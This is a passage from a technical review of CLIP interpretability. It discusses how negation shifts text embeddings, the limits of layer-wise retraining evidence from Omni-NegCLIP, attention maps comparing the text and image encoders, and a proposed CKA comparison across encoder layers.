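The second term doesn't depend on X, so the vector that "not" adds to "dog" can't lower the scores of dog photos in particular, and the first term still raises them. To exclude dogs, the added vector would have to point away from "dog", so each noun would need a different vector. The measured vectors do vary between nouns and may do some of this, but they are small. If the embeddings of "dog" and "not dog" have the same length, a difference vector 31% as long leaves them with a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

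Retraining gives weaker evidence about depth. In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) retrained one layer of the text encoder at a time, along with the final projection, and found that the model's handling of negation improved most when that layer was an early one. This doesn't show that CLIP normally represents negation in its early layers, because changing an early layer also changes the input to every later layer. Retraining the first six layers together was barely better than retraining all 12. On a test of objects missing from the photo, the scores were 64.55% and 63.18%. That would be a difference of six examples if the test has 440, as the percentages suggest.

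### Comparing the two encoders

Little direct evidence compares the intermediate layers of the two encoders. *VLMShield* (2026) shows attention maps from both for one example, a question about whether a garage or a living room is bigger. In the text encoder, the end-of-text token's attention is spread evenly in the first three layers and concentrates on words such as "garage" and "living" in the middle ones. In the image encoder, the class token's attention moves from the whole picture to the regions that show the two rooms. A single example can't establish that attention generally shifts in the same way in both encoders, and similar attention patterns don't show that the vectors represent the same things. The modules that predict image-layer statistics from text don't help with this comparison, because they take the final text embedding as input.

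CKA, which Xia and colleagues used to compare image layers, would allow a proper comparison between image and text layers because it works on vectors of different lengths. Researchers could run photos through the image encoder and their captions through the text encoder, then measure whether photos that are similar at one image layer have captions that are similar at a given text layer. CLIP's training matches the encoders only at their outputs, so block 6 of one need not correspond to block 6 of the other. For ViT-B/32, the comparison would therefore have to cover all 144 pairs of blocks, with shuffled captions as a baseline.
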